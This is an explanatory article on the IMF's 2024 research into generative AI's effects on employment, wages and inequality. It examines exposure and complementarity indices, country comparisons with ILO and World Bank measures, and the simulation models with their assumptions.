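# Daniel Garcia-Macia and the IMF's 2024 estimates of generative AI's effects on jobs, incomes and inequality

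## The June 2024 note and the job exposure estimates behind it

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and advises them on economic policy, and its economists publish some of their research as Staff Discussion Notes. One of these, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), came out on June 17, 2024. Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of text, images and other material and then produces new content of the same kind. The note examines how taxes and public spending could spread the gains from generative AI and soften its effects on workers. Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij led the project, and their co-authors were Daniel Garcia-Macia, Fernanda Brollo, Tibor Hanappi, Li Liu and Anh D. M. Nguyen. The note doesn't specify who did what, so its results should be credited to all seven. Their views are not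 necessarily the IMF's.

Garcia-Macia was then an economist in the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, which produced the note. The IMF staff profile, *Daniel Garcia-Macia*, lists a Stanford doctorate from 2016, a move to the Asia and Pacific Department in 2024 and a post as deputy division chief in the strategy department from 2026. Its publication list includes two papers later than June 2024, both about industrial policy rather than AI.

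The IMF's estimate that about 40 percent of the world's jobs are exposed to AI comes from *Gen-AI*, a January 2024 note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and six colleagues, none of whom wrote the June note. In the June note, Brollo and colleagues made no exposure estimates of their own. They relied on earlier research to say that white-collar workers are the most exposed and that developing economies are less exposed because they have fewer high-skill jobs.

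The note added a study of industrial robots and a simulation. The study covered local labor markets across the United States between 2000 and 2007. Wages fell about two-thirds less in states with generous unemployment insurance, but insurance made no difference to the effect on employment. One more robot per thousand workers raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, and most of that rise disappeared where cash assistance was more generous. Because robots took over manual and routine work, these findings apply to office work only by analogy. The simulation modeled an economy in which machines or software take over part of the work. It used exposure estimates loosely, as a reason to assume a smaller and slower shock in developing economies.

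Both notes rely on a few terms. *Exposure* is the overlap between what AI applications can do and the abilities an occupation requires; an exposed worker may gain or lose. *Complementarity* is the potential of AI to assist workers in an exposed occupation rather than replace them. *Displacement* is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines or software, and *automation*, as defined in the June note, is the technological advance that causes it. The *labor income share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. A concern in the June note is that automation would push this share down further.

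### Scoring exposure and complementarity

The exposure scores come from an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. They started with ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. A crowd-sourced table scores how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, gets 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure, *A*. The weights come from O*NET, a database of nearly 1,000 occupations that the US Department of Labor started in 1998. They are the prevalence of the ability in the occupation, *L*, and its importance there, *I*. The occupation's exposure is then

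exposure = Σ(*A* × *L* × *I*) ÷ Σ(*L* × *I*)

with both sums running over the 52 abilities. This is a weighted average. An occupation scores high when the abilities it leans on most are the ones that AI applications relate to most closely.

Judges and clerical workers both score high, since both spend their days on text. Yet few people expect the same future for the two jobs, and the index has nothing in it to separate them. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, tried to supply the missing piece. They reasoned that software replaces a worker only where people let it run without supervision, and that this depends on the setting of the job as well as its tasks. O*NET describes 57 "work contexts", and they picked 11 that seemed relevant, adding a measure of how much education and training the job needs. These make six components:

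- communication: face-to-face discussion, public speaking
- responsibility: for outcomes, for other people's health
- physical conditions: work outdoors, physical closeness to others
- criticality: the consequences of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions
- routine: how automated the job already is (reversed, so that less automation scores higher), and how unstructured the work is
- skills: O*NET's "job zone", a grade from 1 to 5 for the preparation the job requires

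Each item runs up to 100. Averaging within each component, then across the six, and dividing by 100 gives the complementarity score, θ. The lowest θ is 0.31, for hand cutters and trimmers, and the highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The median is 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues then marked exposure down where complementarity is high:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

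where θ_min is the lowest score, 0.31. Hand cutters keep all of their exposure. An occupation at the median keeps 73 percent of it, and the oral surgeons keep 53 percent. (The annex of the January note has this formula with a bracket missing. Read literally, it would give the surgeons a negative multiplier.)

Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of contexts was a matter of judgment. They recomputed the score leaving out one component at a time and found that none had an excessive influence. In slides on the January note, the IMF (2024) reported much the same, but noted that skills clearly matter for the scores of managers, professionals and technicians. These checks show that the index is stable, but not that it predicts who will lose work, since nobody tested it against actual job losses.

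For the headline figures, Cazzaniga and colleagues split each index at its median and sorted occupations into three groups, rather than using the adjusted score. Judges have high exposure and high complementarity, because societies are unlikely for now to let unsupervised software make rulings, and AI would more probably help judges work faster. Clerical workers have high exposure and low complementarity, which puts them at greater risk of displacement. The third group contains all low-exposure occupations, such as dishwashers, whatever their complementarity. Cazzaniga and colleagues reasoned that whether AI would assist or replace a worker matters little if it has little relevance to the job.

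### The results by country and by worker

Cazzaniga and colleagues applied this sorting to employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. They describe the sample as 142 countries, but according to their annex, the chart showing these shares covers only 125. The group averages give more weight to countries with larger working-age populations.

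| Share of employment, percent | High exposure, total | of which high complementarity | of which low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Emerging market economies | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 |

About 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed. According to the summary of the January note, "about half" of the exposed jobs in advanced economies are at risk of harm; the actual figure is 33 out of 60, a little more than half. In low-income countries a smaller share of jobs is exposed, but by this measure more of those exposed jobs are replaceable, 18 out of 26, or nearly 70 percent.

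High-exposure employment varies widely within country groups, from about 46 to 78 percent among advanced economies and from about 4 to 46 percent among low-income countries. Most of the variation comes from the mix of occupations. Nearly 30 percent of British workers are professionals, while over 30 percent of Indian workers are in agriculture, where exposure is very low. Using more detailed occupational data, Cazzaniga and colleagues put high-exposure employment at almost 70 percent in the United Kingdom, about 60 percent in the United States, 41 percent in Brazil and 26 percent in India.

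Within countries, women are usually more exposed than men. Pizzinelli and colleagues studied those four countries along with Colombia and South Africa. They found 68 percent of American women in high-exposure occupations, compared with 51 percent of men. In Brazil, the figures were 52 percent for women and 32 percent for men. India is the exception, at 24 percent of women and 28 percent of men, because so many Indian women do farm work. Women's exposed jobs divide about evenly between high and low complementarity, so women could both gain more and lose more from AI than men.

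Education makes a larger difference. In most of the six countries, around 90 percent of college graduates work in high-exposure occupations, compared with less than 20 percent of people who did not finish high school. But most of the graduates' extra exposure is in high-complementarity jobs, the more favorable kind. In Britain, the share of workers in exposed, low-complementarity jobs rises only from 26 percent among the least educated to 36 percent among graduates, while the share in exposed, high-complementarity jobs rises from 17 percent to over 50 percent.

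The same pattern holds for earnings. Jobs at risk of displacement are spread fairly evenly across the pay scale, whereas in earlier automation the risk was highest in the middle. The jobs that AI could assist are concentrated among the best paid. Whether this widens inequality depends on how much AI ends up helping in those jobs, which the exposure data alone don't show.

### What "60 percent exposed" means

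The 60 percent figure for advanced economies is the share of jobs exposed to AI. It does not imply that AI can do 60 percent of the work or that it will remove 60 percent of the jobs, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a country has 100 workers in ten occupations. Ranked by exposure, the lower five are dancers, roofers, dishwashers, cleaners and farm laborers, and the upper five are teachers, lawyers, managers, clerks and accountants. The upper five are above the median, so they count as high-exposure. If 60 of the 100 workers are in those five occupations, the country is "60 percent exposed". That figure is the same whether AI can do a tenth of the work in each of the upper five or half of it. If AI can do none of the work in the lower five, it can do 6 percent of the country's work in the first case and 30 percent in the second. Another country with the same occupations and the same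 AI, but with 26 of its 100 workers in the upper five, would be 26 percent exposed.

The figure therefore describes where workers fall in a ranking of occupations. Half the occupations count as highly exposed by definition, and half would have done so even if the ranking had been based on the software of 2010. For the same reason, the large advances in AI since 2024 would leave the figure unchanged if they raised every occupation's score equally. The ILO has cautioned more generally that exposure indicators are not, on their own, predictions of job losses.

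Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the Felten index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of workers exposed in absolute terms, and that trying to produce one would not be prudent. All five co-wrote the January note with three others. It came out three months later and opened with such a figure, 40 percent. The caveat that the scores are relative appears several pages after that. The note's comparisons between countries and between groups of workers are more reliable than its totals, because the index measures relative exposure.

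### Assumptions about tasks, countries and society

Even as a ranking, the method has weak points. It treats the tasks in each occupation and the size of each sector as fixed, so the scores leave out new tasks and jobs, which new technologies have historically created. It also treats workers in the same occupation as equally affected, although a lawyer who can't use AI tools may lose out to one who can. And if AI makes some professionals much more productive, employers may need fewer of them, even in an occupation with high complementarity. Cazzaniga and colleagues therefore considered their results more relevant to the short and medium term.

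The classification of individual occupations can also be unreliable. Pizzinelli and colleagues put surgeons in the low-exposure half, with the highest complementarity of any occupation, but the January note gives surgeons as an example of high exposure.

A more serious problem for the global figures is that O*NET describes American jobs. Applying it to other countries assumes that an accountant or a farmer does the same things everywhere. In a World Bank paper, *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) pointed out that the American version of an occupation is likely to involve more sophisticated tasks, so the method will tend to overstate exposure in poorer countries. Broad occupational categories make this worse. In the United States, 47 percent of agricultural workers are production managers, while in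 low-income countries about the same share are subsistence farmers or crop laborers.

Surveys that ask workers what they do on the job support the objection. In the ILO paper *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) used such surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries did substantially less non-routine analytical work, such as reading and creative problem-solving, even within occupations that rank as highly exposed. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) adjusted the Felten index for such differences. On the adjusted index, workers in low-income countries scored about 0.8 of a US standard deviation below those in high-income countries, largely because tasks differ within the same occupation. The January note's exposure estimate of 26 percent for low-income countries is therefore probably too high, even by the note's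 own definition.

Then there is the idea that society will shield some workers. A high θ partly reflects a guess that people will go on wanting a human to make grave decisions. Pizzinelli and colleagues knew that this could change, and put a weight *w* between 0 and 1 in front of the complementarity term:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − *w* × (θ − θ_min))

The shield is at full strength at *w* = 1 and gone at *w* = 0. Halving the weight raises the oral surgeons' remaining exposure from 53 to about 77 percent. The gap in adjusted exposure between the advanced economies and most of the emerging ones almost closes at full weight but remains substantial at half weight. The finding that rich and middle-income countries face similar risks of replacement therefore depends on the shield staying strong. It may fade at different speeds in different countries, or not at all. A country with few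 doctors might welcome AI consultations early, while a backlash elsewhere could make the rules stricter. If the shield does fade, much of the added risk would fall on well-paid professionals, because it protects them most.

### Why later measures give smaller totals

Demombynes and colleagues applied the same Felten index to 25 countries with 3.5 billion people. They classed only 12 percent of workers in low-income countries as highly exposed, and 15 percent in lower-middle-income countries. Much of the difference between their 12 percent and the January note's 26 percent comes from their higher cut-off. They divided the scores into four bands and counted only the top one, while Cazzaniga and colleagues counted everything above the middle. They also used more detailed occupation codes and a different set of countries, only four of them low-income. Their average scores, which don't depend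 on a cut-off, show the same pattern of exposure rising with country income. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean is 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income, 49 in upper-middle-income and a little over 60 in high-income.

The ILO's index uses different data. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, scored nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official classification of occupations, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models. Each score estimates how feasible it is to automate the task with generative AI alone. Occupations that pass the threshold fall into four grades, based on their average score and how much their task scores vary. Párraga Pérez (2025) reported in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* that about 25 percent of workers worldwide have some exposure and 3.3 percent are in the highest grade.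 This led to headlines such as UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), although UN News added in the same headline that the real risk was transformation, not replacement.

The 2025 index put exposure at 34 percent in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler applied it to 135 countries in 2026 and got about 32 and 15 percent. These totals are well below the IMF's 60 and 26 percent, mainly because an occupation counts as exposed only if its task scores reach a certain level, which need not put half of all occupations above it. The index also covers a narrower range of technology than the Felten index, which includes applications such as image recognition. The lower totals don't mean that jobs became less exposed between 2024 and 2026. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler cite a review of twelve indices whose results vary widely with the task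 data and the way of measuring what AI can do. The studies of generative AI in that review agree that clerical, professional and managerial work is the most exposed.

Limited access to electricity and the internet lowers the practical figures further. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed on the ILO index, but only a tenth of those workers have internet access, so about 1.2 percent of all workers could use the technology. The lack of access mostly affects jobs that AI could assist. The office jobs it might replace tend to be online already, even in poor countries, so the losses in those countries could come before the gains.

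The measures conflict on how many jobs are at risk in low-income countries. The January note puts 18 percent of employment there in the group at risk of displacement, while Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler put less than 3 percent in the two grades where automation is the main danger. The most likely reason is again that the IMF divides jobs at the median. A job falls in its risk group if it ranks in the upper half for exposure and the lower half for training, responsibility and the other components, whether or not software could do most of its tasks. The ILO's upper grades require high scores on most of a job's tasks, and in low-income countries few people outside offices have jobs like that. For a finance ministry in such a country, the ILO figure is the better guide to how many workers generative AI might replace in the near term.

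## January 2024: scenarios for British incomes and inequality

Exposure figures don't show how AI would affect incomes, so Cazzaniga and colleagues simulated its arrival in the British economy. Brollo and colleagues used the results as a benchmark in their June note. The results also cover income distribution, which the June note's own model lacks. The simulations compare the economy's steady state before AI with its steady state after it has fully adjusted, and leave out the years in between.

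### How AI reaches incomes in the model

The people in the model differ in productivity and wealth. Their work consists of many tasks, and either a worker or a machine does each one. The January note took the model from a paper that three of its co-authors were still writing, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*. In the finished version, the wage for a given kind of work is

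wage = (1 − α) × (η ÷ *l*) × *Y*

where α is the share of the tasks that machines do, η is the weight of that work in the economy's output, *l* is the amount of labor in it and *Y* is total output. AI changes wages in three ways. Displacement raises α. Complementarity raises η for the work that AI assists, and because the weights must add up to one, it lowers η for other work. Productivity gains raise *Y*, which lifts every wage.

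Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose accountants do 70 percent of the tasks in their work, AI cuts this to 60 percent, and total output grows by 10 percent. Their wage falls by about 6 percent. If the weight of accounting also rises by 10 percent, their wage rises by about 4 percent instead. Cleaners, whose tasks AI can't do, would gain 10 percent from the higher output if the weight of cleaning stayed the same. If that weight falls by 10 percent, their wage falls by 1 percent.

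Cazzaniga and colleagues chose the United Kingdom because it is highly exposed, and took incomes and assets from a national survey. For this analysis, they counted an occupation as exposed if it was among the most exposed occupations that together make up 30 percent of hours worked, a stricter cut-off than the median they used for the country totals. Rockall and colleagues found that, by this measure, about 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are exposed, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. Both versions assume that AI spreads to its full potential.

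The January model does not determine how much work AI takes over, so Cazzaniga and colleagues set the amount by assuming that the labor income share falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. All three scenarios assume this fall, so none of them is evidence that AI will cause it.

### The three scenarios

With low complementarity, AI only slightly raises demand for the occupations it can assist. Output rises almost 10 percent, mainly because there is more capital per worker. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, rises only a little. High earners lose the most tasks, so labor income falls at the top and wage inequality narrows.

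With high complementarity, the total gain stays about the same, because the model treats complementarity as a shift of demand from some occupations to others. But more of the gain goes to high earners. Low earners' total income falls by 2 percent, while top earners' rises by almost 8 percent. The share of top earners whom AI harms drops from almost 15 percent to under 5 percent, and wage inequality rises.

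In the third scenario, AI also makes workers more productive, especially in the occupations it assists. Output rises by 16 percent and total factor productivity by almost 4 percent. Everyone gains, from 2 percent at the bottom to almost 14 percent at the top, so wage inequality still rises. The January note's statement that incomes could rise for most workers is based on this scenario.

All of these are one-time changes in level. An output gain of 10 percent means the economy is 10 percent larger after the adjustment, not that it grows by an extra 10 percent a year.

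### Why wealth inequality rises in every scenario

Wage inequality can rise or fall because displacement and complementarity have opposite effects on it. Exposure rises with income, so displacement hits high earners hardest. Complementarity also rises with income, up to about the 75th percentile, so the benefits go mostly to the upper half. Cazzaniga and colleagues separated the two effects in an annex. Inequality rose when they spread displacement evenly and kept complementarity as in the data. When they instead kept displacement as in the data and removed complementarity, the largest income gains went to the bottom of the distribution and income inequality fell.

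Nothing similar offsets the effect on wealth. When AI capital takes over tasks, demand for capital grows, interest rates rise by almost 0.4 percentage points in all three scenarios, and assets gain value. High earners own most of the assets, so their total income rises in each scenario, even where their pay falls.

This result depends on returns staying high permanently, which requires that savings never fully catch up with the demand for capital. Rockall and colleagues ensured this by giving every household about a 4.5 percent chance each year of losing all its wealth. They concede that this is unrealistic but use it to represent real obstacles to accumulation, such as obsolete technology and incomplete inheritance. When they made the supply of capital less responsive, wages were lower and the richest gained more, so a more responsive supply should have the opposite effect.

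### How far the assumptions drive the results

The 5.5-point fall in the labor share is the scenarios' weakest assumption. Melina, in *AI, Work, Macroeconomic Impacts, and Distribution*, a set of slides on the January note, describes it as the change "from automation over 1980-2014". But the note lists other causes of falling labor shares in that period, including trade, higher markups and weaker unions. If those causes explain part of the British decline, the scenarios assign AI a larger shock than automation caused. AI could also prove more disruptive than the machines of that era, which would make the shock too small, and historical data can't show which is the case.

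The productivity gain in the third scenario also comes from other research. Cazzaniga and colleagues assume that AI adds close to 1.5 percentage points a year to workers' productivity growth for ten years, a figure from the low end of firm-level studies. Gains within firms that adopt AI need not carry over to a whole economy, so even a low-end figure may not be cautious. The scenario's 16 percent gain in output largely follows from this assumption, because an extra 1.5 percent a year compounds to about 16 percent over a decade, and with the amount of labor in the model held constant, output rises by as much as output per worker does.

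The scenarios assume no policy response and keep taxes, benefits and the ownership of AI unchanged, although according to the January note, government choices will probably shape the outcome. They also assume no unemployment. Workers lose tasks and pay but keep their jobs, and they can't move to another occupation. The model therefore doesn't cover how to support people through the transition, which is the main concern of the June note.

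The British results may not carry over to other countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues tried versions of the model with features of emerging economies. Higher initial inequality made wealth inequality rise more, and it also made wage inequality fall more because exposed workers were more concentrated at the top. Lower exposure to AI weakened both effects. Wealthy people in such countries may also own foreign shares that gain from AI, so wealth gaps could widen even where local firms hardly use it.

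### What changed in the full paper

Rockall and colleagues published the finished model in April 2025. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything. They also ran the model on the earlier wave of automation, which displaced mostly low-paid routine work. The model's wage changes matched the actual changes in Britain fairly well, except that the lowest-paid workers did better than in the model, probably in part because of the minimum wage.

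| Change between steady states | Capital share of income (points) | Output (%) | Average wage (%) | Wage Gini (points) | Wealth Gini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +5.5 | +9.6 | +0.2 | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI, displacement only | +5.5 | +10.6 | +0.2 | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| AI with complementarity | +5.5 | +10.6 | +0.2 | −0.22 | +7.16 |
| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | +5.5 | +12.2 | +1.6 | −0.22 | +7.16 |
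| AI, firms choose how much to adopt | +10.2 | +20.7 | −0.5 | −3.91 | +13.67 |

In the January note, high complementarity turned the fall in wage inequality into a rise, but in the full paper it only shrinks the fall from 1.73 points to 0.22, leaving wage inequality almost unchanged. Whether wage inequality rises or falls depends on how strongly complementarity shifts demand, which nobody has measured. Rockall and colleagues multiplied each group's weight by one plus its complementarity score, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. Under that rule, a group with an average score of 0.6 gains only about 7 percent relative to a group with 0.5. A stronger shift would push wage inequality back up.

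The output gain in the most productive scenario also shrank, from 16 percent to about 12. The wealth Gini still rises by about 7 points whatever happens to wages. The displacement-only run helps explain why. In that run, output grows by 10.6 percent and the average wage by 0.2 percent, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

The last row of the table drops the 5.5-point assumption and lets firms decide how much AI to use. In this version, a complex task needs more capital than a simple one, while the labor it needs stays the same. Before AI, a firm automates every task up to the complexity *q*\* at which a machine costs as much as a worker:

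*q*\* = (*w* ÷ (ψ × *R*))^(1/λ)

Here *w* is the wage, ψ the efficiency of labor, *R* the cost of capital and λ how steeply capital needs rise with complexity. Rockall and colleagues set λ at 3, so doubling the wage raises the cut-off by 26 percent. AI reduces the capital that a task needs, but firms must pay to adopt it. Because AI is best at the work of highly paid people, firms save more by adopting it than they saved with earlier automation. They adopt so much AI that capital's share of income rises by 10.2 percentage points, nearly twice the assumed figure, and the average wage falls slightly even though output grows by a fifth.

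That makes 5.5 points look low, but this run also relies on a borrowed figure. Rockall and colleagues assumed that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 percent between 2014 and 2048, because the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots fell that much in the UK between 1980 and 2014. The run also extends the displacement-only version, so its large fall in wage inequality doesn't account for the help AI may give high earners. Like the earlier versions, it doesn't include new occupations of the kind the internet created.

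Because the model lets firms choose, Rockall and colleagues could use it to test a 15 percent tax on capital, with the revenue paid out equally to all households. Compared with the same AI economy without the tax, the wealth Gini fell by 3.74 points, but output fell by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. Output would end up about 12 percent below its level before AI. This result is relevant to the June note, in which Brollo and colleagues recommended stronger general taxes on capital income. The output loss is so large for a tax that raises 5.6 percent of GDP because firms in the model cut back sharply when capital becomes more expensive. The result is weak evidence against any particular tax, and Rockall and colleagues left a full analysis of the best policy to later work.

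### Inequality between countries

The British model can't show whether AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries. The January note raised the possibility, with the example of call centers that leave emerging economies once AI can do the work, but didn't model it. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, did so with an IMF model of the world economy that links regions through trade and investment. They treated AI as a rise in total factor productivity and scaled it for each region:

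regional gain = benchmark gain × (*E* × *P*) ÷ (*E*₀ × *P*₀) × access

*E* is the region's exposure and *P* is its preparedness, measured by an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills and labor policies, innovation and regulation. *E*₀ and *P*₀ are the same measures for the benchmark country. Access to chips, data and other AI technology equals 1 when nothing restricts it. The benchmark gains of 1.3 and 3.4 percent over ten years come from the British simulations, so the global results also depend on the 5.5-point assumption. Rescaling for the United States raises the gains to 1.5 and 4.3 percent.

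| Rise in GDP after ten years, percent | High productivity growth | Low productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging economies: Latin America, Middle East, Africa and others | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging economies: Asia, Russia and others | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |
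| Rest of the world | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| World | nearly 4 | 1.3 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures for the United States, 5.6 and 1.9 percent. China is well prepared, but its large manufacturing sector reduces its exposure. According to the abstract, the growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. In these results, the American gain is exactly double and the other advanced economies' gains are less than double. The ratio is above two only in comparison with the "rest of the world" group, which consists mainly of poor countries.

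The formula gives a smaller gain to any region with less exposure and preparedness, so it determined the direction of the result in advance. The simulation adds an estimate of the size of the gap between regions. That estimate may be too small, since the exposure scores for poor countries are probably too high.

Cerutti and colleagues also varied the other two inputs. When they halved the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, to represent limits on access to AI technology, GDP gains there fell by about one percentage point on average. The US gain was then more than three times the gain in low-income countries. In another run, they raised the preparedness of every emerging and low-income group to the level of its best-prepared member, for example from 0.50 to 0.63 in the Asian group. This narrowed the gap, but a large part of it remained. Their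 model doesn't include the distribution of wages or wealth within countries, so it can't show who in a poor country would receive the gain.

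## June 2024: the note's own simulation of automation

The June note's simulation covers unemployment and the years of adjustment, which the British scenarios leave out. Brollo and colleagues modeled workers who lose jobs and search for new ones, and followed the economy quarter by quarter. They also drew on evidence about earlier technologies.

### Evidence from robots, software and taxes

The robot results come from *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024), which one of the note's seven authors published a month earlier. Brollo compared US commuting zones, which are local labor markets, by how many robots their industries adopted between 2000 and 2007. An industry may buy robots because it is already in trouble, so Brollo used robot adoption in European countries to isolate the US adoption that came from advances in the technology. One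 more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase over the period, lowered the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points and hourly wages by about 0.8 percent, relative to other zones.

Wages fell less in states with above-median unemployment benefits, mainly because workers without a college degree lost less. Brollo attributes this to benefits giving people time to find work that suited their skills. Employment did not fall more in the generous states, and Brollo cited this in reply to the suggestion that benefits had raised the average wage by leading the least productive workers to stop working. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having a higher minimum wage, which might protect pay without much effect on employment. Unlike cash assistance, generous unemployment insurance did not remove the rise in poverty.

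For software, the June note cites Aum and Shin's *Is Software Eating the World?* (2022), which used data on Korean firms to estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms swap one input for another when relative costs change. The estimate was 1.7, meaning that when software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 1.7 percent more of it per worker. When the elasticity is above 1, a cheaper input takes a larger share of firms' spending, so cheaper software reduces labor's share. The estimate for equipment was 0.5, so cheaper equipment raises labor's share. In a later version, Aum and Shin attributed two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labor share between 1990 and 2018 to software. Substitution and higher markups, the margins firms add to their costs, contributed equally.

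Brollo and colleagues also regressed the labor share of income on tax rates. In advanced economies, a one-point cut in the corporate tax rate was associated with a 0.1-point fall in the labor share, and a one-point increase in the top personal rate with a 0.11-point fall. Between 2005 and 2018, the average corporate rate fell by 3.8 points and the top personal rate rose by 1.8. Based on the regression, these changes together correspond to a 0.58-point fall in the labor share.

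The corporate part of that estimate is weak. A box in the note presents it as a result for 42 advanced and emerging economies, but the annex shows that it is statistically significant only for the advanced ones, and only at the 10 percent level (a coefficient of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.06). For all countries together, the coefficient is close to zero. Some of the effect may also come from self-employed people reporting their earnings as profits when profits are taxed less. None of this evidence measures the effects of generative AI.

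### How the model works

The model economy has two sectors of equal size, and only one of them experiences the automation shock. Each sector uses labor, traditional capital such as buildings, and automated capital, meaning machines or software that can do the work of labor. Production takes place in two steps. Labor and automated capital first combine into a bundle, *v*:

*v* = [*s*^(1/ε) × *n*^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−*s*)^(1/ε) × (*A* × *m*)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

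Here *n* is labor, *m* is automated capital, *A* is the productivity of automated capital, and *s* sets the weight of labor. The elasticity ε is 2.5, so firms replace workers readily when automated capital gets better or cheaper. The bundle then combines with traditional capital, *k*, to make the sector's output, *y*:

*y* = [*a*^(1/σ) × *k*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*)^(1/σ) × *v*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight of traditional capital is *a*, and the elasticity σ is 0.5. Because σ is below 1, the bundle and traditional capital are complements, so a firm that does more work, by whatever means, also needs more buildings. Brollo and colleagues chose the weights so that labor starts with 61 percent of income and traditional capital with 35 percent, which leaves about 4 percent for automated capital. The economy combines the two sectors' output so that each sector always receives half of total spending.

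The labor market has frictions. About 6 percent of jobs end each quarter, and an unemployed worker has a 45 percent chance of finding a job within the quarter. These rates produce an initial unemployment rate of 7 percent. Unemployment benefits replace half of the previous wage. During the transition, hiring a new worker also costs the employer up to 15 percent of the wage, for instance for retraining.

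The simulation has three kinds of household: firm owners, employed workers and unemployed workers. Workers can't fully insure themselves against losing their jobs, so they save more and spend less when the risk rises, which deepens a downturn.

### The baseline

In the baseline, automated capital in one sector becomes four times as productive by 2030 (a 300 percent increase), or about 26 percent more productive each year if the rise starts in 2024. Policy doesn't change, and the economy approaches its new steady state in about 15 years.

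Employment in the affected sector falls by 20 percent. Firms there can get the same work from automated capital at a quarter of the previous cost, so they use more of it and employ fewer people. The sectors start out equal in size, so the loss is about 10 percent of all jobs.

Wages nevertheless rise by about 15 percent. The affected sector's products become cheaper and more plentiful, which makes the economy richer. Half of all spending still goes to the other sector, where automated capital has not improved, so firms there need more workers to meet the higher demand for their products. Since workers can move between sectors, this demand for labor raises pay generally. Output rises by roughly 40 percent, according to an illustrative calculation from the note's equations, which the next part explains.

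Unemployment first rises and then ends below its starting point. The affected sector could in principle shrink by a fifth over 15 years just by hiring less, since 6 percent of its jobs end every quarter anyway. But unemployment rises because moving workers between sectors is costly, so firms advertise fewer jobs. Later, the other sector's hiring more than makes up for the losses. The size of the temporary rise therefore depends heavily on the retraining cost, for which Brollo and colleagues cite no data.

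The unemployed suffer most in the meantime. Benefits are their only income in the model, so their consumption falls sharply. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge that white-collar workers with savings could cope better. In the long run, benefits rise with wages, and the unemployed consume more than the unemployed did before the shock.

The IMF's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), a blog post about the note, warned that AI could put "large swaths of the labor force out of work for extended periods". That is a harsher transition than the note's baseline, in which about a tenth of jobs shift between sectors over 15 years. Brollo and colleagues considered faster disruption possible. They used the model mainly to compare policies, and found that a temporary increase in unemployment benefits improved welfare more than a permanent one.

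### The half-size run and a check on the numbers

Brollo and colleagues repeated the simulation with a shock about half as large, similar in size to the one in the January note. Output rose by about 17 percent, close to the top of the January range of 10 to 16 percent. The labor income share fell by 10 points in the affected sector and by 5 points in the whole economy, close to the 5.5 points that Cazzaniga and colleagues had assumed. The two different models therefore respond similarly to a shock of a given size, but their agreement isn't evidence that AI will deliver a shock that large.

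In this run, workers' total pay rises even though labor's share of income falls. If national income starts at 100, labor receives 61 and capital owners receive 39. Afterward, income is 117, of which labor receives 56 percent, or about 65.5, and capital owners receive about 51.5. Workers as a group gain 7 percent, while capital owners gain 32 percent and receive nearly three-quarters of the total increase.

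The 10-point drop follows mostly from the elasticity of 2.5, as a simple calculation shows. It is an illustration, not the note's own. When input prices stay fixed, a rise in the productivity of automated capital changes its income relative to labor's by

(productivity multiple)^(ε − 1)

Half of a 300 percent increase is 150 percent, which multiplies productivity by 2.5. With ε at 2.5, the ratio of automated capital's income to labor's rises by a factor of 2.5^1.5, or about fourfold. Automated capital started with 4 percent of the sector's income and labor with 61 percent. If traditional capital keeps its 35 percent, automated capital and labor split the remaining 65 percent in a ratio of about 16 to 61. Labor's share then falls by 9 points, to about 52 percent.

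The calculation comes closer to the full model when wages and the sectors' prices can adjust but the cost of capital and total employment stay fixed. It then gives a drop of 11 points in the sector and 5 in the economy, with output up 17 percent. For the baseline shock, it gives a 16 percent wage gain and a 23 percent fall in the affected sector's employment, close to the reported 15 and 20 percent. The same calculation gives an output gain of about 42 percent, which should therefore be roughly right.

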